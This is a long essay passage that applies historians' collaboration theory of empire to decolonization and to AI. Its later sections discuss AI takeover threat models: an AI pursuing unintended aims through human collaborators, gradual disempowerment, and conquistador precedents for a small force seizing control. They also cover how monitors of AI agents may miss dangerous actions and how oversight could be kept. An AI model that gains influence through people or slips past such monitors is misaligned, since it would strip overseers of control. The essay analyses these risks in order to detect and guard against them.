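The timing of independence is the most useful evidence. *Global Patterns of Decolonization, 1500-1987* (Strang 1991) found that the rate at which colonies became independent varied greatly between historical periods but hardly at all with the age of the colony. Strang inferred that the causes were mostly external. If collaboration broke down simply because it had gone on for a long time, older colonies should have become independent first, so the finding counts against that version of Robinson's theory. It also counts against explanations based on slow local changes such as population growth, although a colony's age is only a rough guide to how crowded it was. The finding is compatible with an explanation based on the second colonial occupation, because London imposed that on many colonies at once.

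Costs do not easily explain why Britain left the Gold Coast, which was solvent and earned dollars that Britain badly needed. When Harold Macmillan became prime minister in 1957, he asked for a profit-and-loss account of every colony, and his officials replied that the economic arguments for and against leaving were about even. Costs mattered more in the French empire. Its subjects became citizens in 1946, and African trade unions used this to claim French wages and family allowances, which made the colonies much more expensive to keep. Strang argues that citizenship at home also undermined empire, because a state that based its authority on equal citizens found it hard to justify ruling subjects. Portugal, a dictatorship until 1974, held on to its African colonies longer than Britain or France.

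Many colonies had no revolt, so revolt cannot be the direct cause there. In Kenya, British forces had defeated the Mau Mau fighters by 1956, seven years before independence, but fear of another rising still influenced ministers. "Over everything broods the threat of Mau Mau," the colonial secretary told the cabinet in 1962, in a document Darwin quotes. Governors elsewhere usually had small forces, mostly of local men. Nyasaland's garrison, for example, was one battalion. Britain was also phasing out the conscript army that had fought in Malaya, Kenya and Cyprus.

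Algeria is the hardest case for Robinson's theory. France had many collaborators there, and by the late 1950s more Algerian Muslims were serving with French forces than were fighting inside the country for the nationalists. France also had about 400,000 of its own soldiers there and was winning most of the battles. It left in 1962 because the war had brought down the Fourth Republic, divided the army and damaged relations with its allies.

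International pressure fits the clustering well. In December 1960 the United Nations General Assembly voted 89 to none for a speedy end to colonialism, with nine abstentions that included Britain, France and the United States. Colonial powers could have ignored the vote, as Portugal did, but each new independent state made it harder to tell the next colony to wait. The colonies that Britain kept include Gibraltar and the Falklands, whose people wanted to stay and which Darwin calls colonies by consent.

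Collaboration seems to explain how British rule ended in many colonies, particularly whom officials chose to hand power to. It explains much less about why the whole system ended when it did. The Second World War and the American-Soviet rivalry that followed were probably more important causes of that.

### France and its former African colonies

France came closest to the informal empire that Louis and Robinson described. Félix Houphouët-Boigny, the leading politician in Côte d'Ivoire, was a minister in Paris before he became his country's first president, and he had not wanted a complete break with France. When most of French Africa became independent in 1960, its new governments signed agreements on defence, currency and raw materials. France got bases, uranium and diplomatic support in return for aid, a currency guarantee and, in several cases, protecting African presidents from their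 own armies. In 1964, for example, French troops restored the president of Gabon after a coup.

French soldiers returned to Mali in 2013, at its government's request, to stop an advance by jihadist fighters. They were popular at first, and they stayed as part of a regional force of up to 5,000. But the violence spread to central Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, and many people began to blame France. In November 2021 protesters in Burkina Faso blocked a French supply convoy for days. Army officers knew that presidents who depended on French troops were losing public support for doing so.

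| Country | French forces left | Approximate number | Who ended the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mali | August 2022 | 2,400 | France, after a break with the military government |
| Burkina Faso | February 2023 | 400 | Military government |
| Niger | December 2023 | 1,500 | Military government |
| Chad | January 2025 | 1,000 | President Mahamat Déby |
| Côte d'Ivoire | February 2025 (some trainers stayed) | 600 | Both governments |
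| Senegal | July 2025 | 350 | Elected government |

In the first three countries, soldiers overthrew presidents who had worked with France and then found that defying France was popular. Russia offered the soldiers fighters and did not ask for elections, so they could do without French help. We would expect this from Robinson's later comparison with a market, because a second buyer had improved the collaborators' position.

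The other three cases look less like breakdown. France was already planning to reduce its garrisons, and Alassane Ouattara, the Ivorian president, remained on good terms with Paris. Chad's decision, however, surprised the French, who learned of it hours after their foreign minister had visited. Parts of the old bargain also survived. In 2025 Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger still used the currency that France guaranteed, although Niger announced in June that it would nationalise a uranium mine run by a French company.

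#### Why France did not consider annexation

After the coup in Niger in July 2023, France refused to recognise the new rulers and supported West African governments that threatened to invade, though none did. President Emmanuel Macron refused for two months to withdraw his ambassador, whom soldiers had confined to the embassy, and then brought both the ambassador and the French troops home. Nobody in Paris seriously proposed taking over the country, which a Victorian government might have considered.

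International law is the obvious reason. *Decolonizing Decolonization* describes how a world of fifty states and their dependent territories became one of nearly two hundred states that recognise each other as legal equals. Annexation therefore achieves much less than it used to. When Britain annexed Lagos, other European powers accepted its title, which kept them out. Had France annexed Niger, almost no government would have accepted its title, and Russia could have kept dealing with the men France had overthrown.

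France probably had too few troops to annex Niger anyway. It had about one soldier for every 25 people in Algeria and still gave it up. The same ratio in Niger, which has some 26 million people, would require about a million soldiers, and the French armed forces have only about 200,000. A smaller force might be enough if many Nigeriens supported it, but French rule had less to offer them than it had offered the chiefs and traders of the 1890s, who had no state of their own to lose. French voters would also have had to decide whether to make 26 million new subjects citizens.

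The legal prohibition has not stopped every government. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and claimed four more Ukrainian regions in 2022, and it has faced sanctions and heavy losses in war as a result. But Russia wanted to absorb land on its own border. France wanted bases, uranium and a friendly government in Niger, and it could look for most of these elsewhere.

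## Does the theory carry over to AI systems that act through people?

France had too few soldiers to hold Niger in 2023 without local help, and Robinson's theory depends on shortages of this kind. Artificial intelligence (AI) might remove the shortage, since copying a system that does an official's work is much faster than training another official. An AI system might also be in the empire's position itself, and depend on people to carry out its objectives.

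### Who would the empire and the collaborators be?

Suppose an AI system had an aim nobody meant to give it and pursued that aim across tasks. It could not sign a contract or sit in a parliament, so it would need people who could. A manager who followed its advice might earn higher profits, and in return the system could use the company's money and authority. The manager would still have to satisfy shareholders, staff and the courts. If the advice led to a strike, he would be less useful to the system, much as Tewfik was less useful to Britain once the Egyptian army stopped obeying him.

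A company or government that uses AI to rule is a different case, because the dominant power is made up of people. AI does the work of the empire's clerks, tax collectors and police. The collaborators are the officials, soldiers and workers whom the rulers still need, and AI threatens their position as it becomes able to do their jobs.

| | AI system with aims of its own | Company or government that rules by means of AI |
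|---|---|---|
| Dominant power | The system, perhaps in many copies | Its executives or ministers |
| Collaborators | Managers and officials who act on its advice | Officials, soldiers and workers |
| What they give | Money, access, legal authority | Labour, taxes, obedience |
| What they get | Profit, useful advice, an advantage over rivals | Wages, office, public services |
| Whom they must satisfy | Shareholders, voters, courts, colleagues | Families, unions, neighbours, fellow soldiers |

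A government that replaced its officials with AI would be moving from indirect towards direct rule without annexing anything, because it already has sovereignty over its own citizens. A technology company that gained lasting control over several of a state's important policies would have an informal empire. An AI system cannot hold sovereignty under present law, so the closest parallel to a takeover by one is Egypt after 1882, where British officials ran much of the administration while the khedive kept his title.

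The people who take instructions from an AI system may be unable to tell whether it is doing what a leader asks or pursuing something else, but the remedies differ. Shareholders or voters can remove a leader who misuses the system, though removing him would not help much if the system were not doing what he asked.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose control of their institutions without any AI system trying to take it. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well both because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people to do the work. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of national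 output for over a century, and consumers, who mostly live on what they earn, account for about 70 per cent of spending.

States depend on taxing their citizens' earnings, so they gain from educating them. They also depend on soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, and on officials and judges, who use their own discretion in applying the law. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could weaken all of these forms of dependence at once, as AI businesses paid more of the taxes and AI systems took over more of the policing and legal work. Competition would add to the pressure to replace people, because a firm or country that kept them in charge might fall behind one that did not. Citizens might keep the vote while their government had less and less reason to care how they used it. In the worst outcome, they would be unable to afford land, energy or food even while the economy boomed.

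Gradual disempowerment resembles Robinson's theory, with citizens as the collaborators of their own state. Robinson thought nationalists could end colonial rule by refusing to cooperate, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which states no longer need their citizens' cooperation. But Robinson's theory involves an empire, and informal control, strictly defined, requires a person or system that can decide to impose a penalty. Gradual disempowerment may involve no such person or system, which makes it closer to Reeder's description of informal empire as a pattern that bankers and farmers produced without intending to.

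The best historical evidence for the argument comes from rentier states, which live on income from oil or similar sources and need little from taxpayers. Their governments can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and their citizens tend to take less part in politics. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the use of AI, makes the same comparison but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose rulers spend heavily on citizens while giving them little say in government. People can apparently receive an income from the state without having power over it. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so the institutions that exist when the money arrives probably matter a great deal.

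Colonial history also complicates the idea that institutions treat people well because they need their work. Colonial governments in Africa depended on African labour and taxes, but often obtained them by force. Being needed helps people only if they can refuse to work or pay. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* raises the related doubt that the argument assumes today's institutions already serve people well enough to correct themselves.

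#### The critics

The economist Tyler Cowen objected in *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) that a single person already has almost no bargaining power against everyone else combined. Society rarely exploits this because its members do not collude, and Cowen sees no reason to think that AI systems would collude against people. He doubts, for example, that Chinese and American systems would work together. This is a good objection to the idea that AI systems with their own aims would act together, but it does not answer Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument does not require collusion. Employers who each replace their own workers can push down wages everywhere without agreeing to do so.

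*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the AI safety website Alignment Forum, offers a more damaging objection. Even if wages disappeared, people would still own the companies and machines. They could have AI systems invest for them, and governments could tax the profits. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have little reason to compete to the point of losing control themselves, provided their systems told them the truth about what was happening. On this view, gradual disempowerment is convincing only if the AI is misaligned, meaning it does not do what people want, or if a few people end up with most of the power. The notes' guess is that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is roughly a tenth as likely as those other outcomes.

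If that is right, gradual disempowerment is mainly a way to reach one of the two cases in the table. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* replies that such critics defend each institution by relying on another. For instance, they expect the state to regulate the economy and culture to influence the state. But each institution would depend less on people than before, so the others could rely on it less.

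Owners might also keep their titles and lose their influence. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has no say in how the government spends it. English kings fought to keep this power, and Charles I was executed and James II deposed before the monarchy lost it. This suggests that powerful owners would notice they were losing influence and fight back.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds this kind of conflict missing from gradual scenarios. He complains that their feedback loops only make matters worse, and that society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to act on what they believe AI will do to them, possibly long before it happens, just as depositors who expect a bank to fail can cause it to fail. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt a smooth decline, but organised opposition can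 also lose. Kulveit and colleagues think AI would help states predict protests and stop them early.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a small force can sometimes take over a much larger society with only modest advantages. His examples are three Iberian conquerors. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168. Between 1506 and 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. The conquerors' weapons were better than their opponents' but not overwhelmingly so, and all three men recruited local allies. Cortés and Pizarro each captured an emperor and for a time gave orders through him.

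Kokotajlo imagined a similar process with AI, in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them and the advisers somehow end up as the real rulers. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from the same year, he called military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you", which is close to Robinson's view of how empires worked.

Historians give the local allies an even larger part. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall denies that a few Spaniards brought down great empires very quickly. Publishers Weekly's review of the book says he portrays the conquest as in many respects a civil war between natives. Kokotajlo's own figures for Mexico fit this description, with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 allied warriors making the final attack on the Aztec capital in 1521.

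Many of those allies came from Tlaxcala, a city-state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades and fought Cortés before joining him. In Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021), the archaeologist David Carballo explains that Mesoamerican empires usually taxed the people they conquered and left local politics and religion alone. The Tlaxcalans therefore expected something other than the direct rule that Spain was beginning to impose. They still won partial self-government for the rest of the century, and defended it by presenting themselves as steadfastly loyal. One of their illustrated histories shows a gift of turkeys at the first meeting with Cortés, although other sources record a battle.

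*Sometidos al Cuzco y aliados de España* (Bravo Guerreira, 2003) shows from early chronicles that the Cañari and Chachapoya peoples helped Pizarro in Peru because they hated the Incas, who had conquered them. Those who lived in Cuzco later served the Spanish as guards and messengers and paid no tribute. Even Manco Inca, who eventually led a great revolt, first supported the Spanish because he wanted to drive out an army from Quito. The Spanish sometimes rejected such help. When the lord of Tarama offered 300 warriors, Hernando de Soto suspected the lord's two envoys of treachery, tortured them and sent them home mutilated.

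Allies do not fully explain these conquests. Pizarro captured the emperor Atahualpa in an ambush before he had a large allied army. HistoryNet reports a headcount of 196 Spaniards and only some 500 Chachapoya and Cañari allies inside Cuzco when Manco besieged it. Disease also mattered. Readers persuaded Kokotajlo to add that such conquests might require a time of chaos, but he withdrew the caveat after reading three histories. The caveat still seems reasonable for Peru, where Pizarro arrived during a civil war and an epidemic, though Afonso had no such advantage.

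Kokotajlo chose successful conquerors, and when asked about failures, he estimated that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. The conquests are good evidence that a small force can gain power by joining other people's quarrels. But the conquistadors could live off the land and claim to speak for a king, which no AI system can do. The Tlaxcalans' mistake may be more relevant. They judged their new ally by the empires they already knew, and people working with an unfamiliar kind of AI system could misjudge it in the same way.

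### When administrators are cheap

British district officers in Africa needed chiefs because there were so few officers. AI could change this part of the theory more than any other. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human experts need years of training, whereas a developer can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power. They add that AI officials, if their owners can control them, would not take bribes or build a following. A dominant power with such a staff might take over even if every bargain with its collaborators had held, much as the East India Company did in Awadh.

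However, staff was often a small part of the cost of empire, and in China the expense of conquest and the hostility of rivals mattered much more. A government run by AI would still need most people to obey, or enough force to make them. AI officials could also be hard to control, because copies of one system may all make the same mistake at once or pursue the same unwanted aim, while human officials make different mistakes.

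Cheap AI administrators would also weaken collaborators before replacing them, since a worker whose employer can buy the same work from a machine has to accept less or leave. Refusing to cooperate would be less effective too. The strike and boycott of 1925–26 in Canton and Hong Kong hurt British merchants because the merchants needed Chinese workers and customers, and a business that needed neither could have ignored the protests.

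People would probably not lose all their bargaining power at once. The economic model in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) separates what machines can do from whether automation can pay for its own growth. Before the point the paper calls breakaway, further automation still relies partly on workers' savings, so workers may matter as investors even after machines can do much of their work. People doing the last tasks that machines cannot do might even gain power for a while, because everything else would depend on them.

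### Aims, machines and the law

An Indian prince could guess fairly well what the British would want from him next year, because their interests in revenue and security changed slowly. It is much less clear that present AI systems have stable aims of their own. The same system can behave very differently under different instructions, and its developer may soon replace it with a differently trained version. A bargain needs two parties that each want something for long enough to keep it. A system without lasting aims may cause great harm, but it cannot be an empire in Robinson's sense. This objection does not apply to a company or government that rules through AI, because its leaders supply the aims.

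AI systems also run on machines that people own, power and repair, so their owners can in principle switch them off. China had similar power over its customs service, but that power weakened once the service held the revenue. A ministry that had let its human staff go could still switch off its AI systems, but it might then be unable to pay pensions. If a supplier or the system itself could threaten the ministry with that outcome, the ministry would be under something like informal control. Otherwise it would depend on the systems without being controlled, as a hospital depends on electricity. Owners would have even less power to switch systems off if machines could do the repairs.

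The law now requires people to act for AI systems, though this could change. *How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses corporations that AI systems would run, which it calls A-corps, and accepts that successful ones would accumulate resources. It answers the fear of gradual disempowerment by pointing out that people would still vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Most colonial subjects had no such protection. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that the vote becomes weaker when a government no longer needs its voters for anything else, so elections may not be enough to prevent disempowerment. Power also doesn't always require a legal title, since Robert Hart ran China's customs as an employee.

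### Which conclusions survive?

Robinson's theory applies best to a company or government that rules through AI, because such a ruler has lasting aims and for now still needs people. Its collaborators can limit what it demands, as the Nigerian emirs did, but they would be less able to do so as AI took over more of their work. Robinson's claim that rulers leave when they run out of collaborators therefore holds only if the rulers cannot replace them.

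For an AI system with aims of its own, the theory supports the narrower conclusion that, while the system needed people, it could get only what those people could persuade or force others to accept. An obedient manager whose staff ignored him would therefore be of little use to it. We cannot infer from the theory whether such a system will exist or what it would want.

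## How would one recognise a shift from AI influence to direct AI control?

An AI system could take over the work of an office while its officials kept their titles, much as the British did in Egypt after 1882. A shift to direct control would therefore show less in officials' titles than in what happens when they disagree with the system and what they could still do without it.

### A scale for one task at a time

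An office may depend on AI for one task and hardly use it for another, so it makes sense to judge each task separately, just as one would judge each policy of a country under informal control. The table describes four arrangements. "Credentials" are the passwords and signing keys that let their holder make payments or change records.

| | How often do officials overrule it? | Could the work go on without it? | Who holds the money and credentials? | Who can dismiss it? |
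|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Often | Yes, with little delay | Officials | Any official, by ignoring it |
| Routine approval | Rarely, after little checking | Yes, but slowly | Officials, who pay out on its recommendation | The head of the office |
| Automatic action | Only afterwards, if someone complains | For a short time, or with new staff | The system, within limits that officials set | The head of the office, after finding a replacement |
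| Entrenched control | Never, or without effect | No | The system or its supplier | Nobody, without a penalty they cannot bear |

A system that acts automatically does not yet have direct control if people can stop it and undo what it did. From 2016 an Australian scheme known as Robodebt calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual incomes and demanded repayment, largely without human checks. It used simple arithmetic, not AI. The government was still able to drop the method in 2019 and agree the next year to repay A$721 million.

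The overrule rate is the easiest of these signs to count and to misread. If officials never reject a recommendation, they may have stopped thinking about what they approve, or the recommendations may be good. Historians face the same difficulty with a government that always does what a stronger power wants, but supervisors can test an office by secretly planting errors. Suppose two offices each overrule 1 per cent of recommendations, and supervisors add 20 wrong ones to each office's next batch. If officials catch 18 in one office and 2 in the other, only the first office is really making decisions.

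We can test for dependence in a similar way. If a ministry can switch the system off for a week and still pay its bills, it does not depend on the system very heavily. But neither test shows whose purposes the decisions serve, because a system that nobody can overrule might be pursuing its own aim or doing exactly what a prime minister asked.

### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister responsible for public procurement. It had previously been an assistant on a government website. Firstpost reported that Rama wanted the awarding of contracts to pass "step-by-step" from the ministries to Diella. Taken literally, this meant that Diella would automatically award contracts worth a great deal of public money.

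Diella has a much smaller role than that. McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member*, a law firm's summary of the plans, says that Diella is to help draft specifications, eligibility rules and price limits, and to check bidders' documents. A human expert is to review its recommendations at each stage before they become official. Part of this was still only planned in 2026. Rama said in a speech that year, published by the government's Media and Information Agency in *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, that work on the new electronic procurement system was about to begin. The agency's summary adds that humans will still make the decisions. Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni, and promised that anyone with concerns could check the process by hand, according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*.

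In October 2026, Albania's Constitutional Court rejected a challenge concerning Diella by 39 opposition deputies, mainly on procedural grounds. Its reasons, published in November, also address Diella's status. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the court described Diella as a platform without legal personality or the capacity to act independently. The court held that AI cannot take over powers that the law gives to officials, that those officials remain responsible, and that it must be possible to suspend a system if someone might manipulate its data. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the court's observation that Diella lacks the independent assets of a ministry. According to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), two judges dissented. They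 thought the court should have examined the substance of the case, because a minister has to be a person who can bear political and legal responsibility.

On this evidence, Diella belongs at advice. Officials hold the money, the government can switch the system off, and ministries ran tenders without it until recently. Albania has therefore moved down the scale since the 2025 announcement. But the court ruled on legal powers, and its ruling is little guide to daily practice. An expert could comply with the law while routinely approving every draft. This matters because whoever writes the eligibility rules can often determine who wins. To place Diella with confidence, we would need to know how many of its drafts the experts change.

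Albania may be a better example of leaders ruling through AI than of an AI system with its own aims. The decree on Diella made Prime Minister Rama responsible for it, so any power the ministries lost to Diella would move closer to his office. Jorida Tabaku, an opposition politician, warned that AI could become a black box that centralises power instead of exposing abuses. Rama replied that technology has no friends, but the people who build it do. Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția* reports that prosecutors put the director of the agency that designed Diella, and her deputy, under house arrest in a case that includes allegations of tender-rigging.

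### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

By contrast, in September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its own AI system, Claude, performs. The estimate uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from level 0, no AI involvement, to level 5, no human involvement. At level 4, "leads", Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, 26 per cent of the work had reached level 4 by August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, and none of it had reached level 5.

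Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its internal records from July. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Claude studied how staff carried out each kind of task and how much they used AI, and that a separate Claude model assigned the levels. If that model overrated Claude's contribution, the figure would be too high. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI work is risky and that there is no standard method.

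Even if the 26 per cent is exactly right, it measures only who does the work. Supervisors may do none of it and still decide the result, as an architect decides what a house looks like without laying any bricks. To measure control, we would need to know how often supervisors reject what Claude produces, which the index does not count.

According to Anthropic's monitoring data, about 30,000 AI agents, copies of the system that carry out long tasks, were working at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. An online monitor checks every action before it takes effect, and that month it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person.

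A research project at Anthropic can therefore be at a different point on the scale from the steps within it. Somebody supervises the project, but most individual actions run without approval, within limits that people have set. The low rate of blocking is ambiguous, like a low overrule rate, because the agents may rarely attempt anything dangerous or the monitor may miss it when they do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the constraint on Anthropic's work, which gives the company a reason to check less.

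METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI systems, has since examined part of this by interviewing Anthropic's staff and analysing internal data that the company provided over about 11 weeks. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR's researchers thought AI was responsible for much of the gain, but warned that it might not extend to messier work. Anthropic redacted much of the report, so outsiders cannot fully check it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in response that METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

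If so, Anthropic could still do its research without Claude, though more slowly, and it can still switch Claude off. Much of the work probably falls somewhere between advice and routine approval. The rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months is a reason to repeat the measurement often, preferably with rejection rates included.

### Do people give up their judgement?

An adviser with no formal power may still get its way if it is persuasive enough. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. (The June version was titled *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*.) In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI system without being told which,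 and rated the proposal again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had time to prepare and could win up to £1,000.

The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a non-political chat, and AI moved it 4.6 points further. Coaching the debaters did not close the gap, but the AI advantage over coached debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the AI systems to messages of human length, sent at human speed. These limits reduced the number of checkable claims the systems made in each conversation from about 37 to about 12. People were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

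In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and one with a professional canvasser by 6.6 pence.

These are large effects for conversations of 10 to 15 minutes, but most of the change in opinion did not last. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied. The human effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations in a separate follow-up. An official who consults the same system every day might be influenced much more, but the experiments did not test repeated conversations or involve anyone who would be accountable for a decision at work. They are evidence that advice can be powerful, but they do not show that anyone has handed over a decision.

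Studies of ordinary chatbot use provide more direct evidence of people ceding judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated methods to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for exchanges that risked distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were more common when people discussed relationships or how to live. Some users asked for complete messages to partners or relatives and apparently sent them word for word. The risk had grown over time, and users gave the riskier conversations higher ratings.

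One in a thousand is a small share, but of a very large number of conversations. The researchers could see only what people typed, so they usually could not tell what people did next or what they would have done without Claude. Delegation does not always mean giving up control. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that nearly eight in ten business interactions with Claude were automated, but a firm that automates its invoices may not have given up any judgement it cared about.

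### Which safeguards might transfer?

The right to dismiss the system is the most obvious safeguard. China's government dismissed the first head of its customs service in 1863 without penalty, whereas Tewfik could not dismiss Egypt's two European controllers unless Britain and France agreed. The Albanian court's requirement that officials must be able to suspend a system has the same purpose. But the right is of little use if the office cannot work without the system. Dismissal may also change less than expected. After Beijing dismissed Aglen in 1927, the customs revenue was still committed to foreign creditors. Similarly, replacing one AI model with the next version from the same company may make little difference to a ministry.

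Separate custody of funds would help keep dismissal possible. Foreign control of China's customs became much stronger once the service held the revenue it had previously only assessed. By analogy, a system that calculates payments should not also have the credentials to release them. This takes time, and an official who releases thousands of payments a day will probably stop reading them. Separate custody also doesn't protect against persuasion. In Hackenburg and colleagues' charity experiment, the AI system had no access to anyone's money, and people gave it away themselves. Their results suggest an easy safeguard to add, which is to limit how much and how fast a system can write to the person who approves its recommendations.

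When several AI providers compete, a government can switch from one to another, just as the Nizam of Hyderabad had an alternative to the British while he could still employ French officers. The market currently offers this choice. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the best models of four companies within 25 points of each other in March 2026, in ratings based on users' votes. The 22-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means that users would prefer the higher-rated model only about 53 per cent of the time. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* adds that open models, which a government could run on its own machines, were about four months behind the best closed ones in May.

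But systems with similar scores can still be hard to exchange, because an office may have built its records and procedures around one of them. Similar models may also share the same faults, which makes a second opinion from a competitor less independent than it looks. Rivalry between empires helped keep China from being partitioned, but it hastened the annexation of Lagos. Competing AI companies might similarly press a government to hand over more work sooner to whichever company moves first.

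All of these safeguards depend on people who can still do the work. When the last foreign head of China's customs resigned in 1950, the service had Chinese officers who could replace him. When an AI system can do the job more cheaply, managers under pressure to save money will be tempted to let such people go.

Experienced staff can also lose their skills while still in their jobs. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the change and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain some of the fall. If the effect is real, staff would need to do some of the work regularly without AI to keep their skills.
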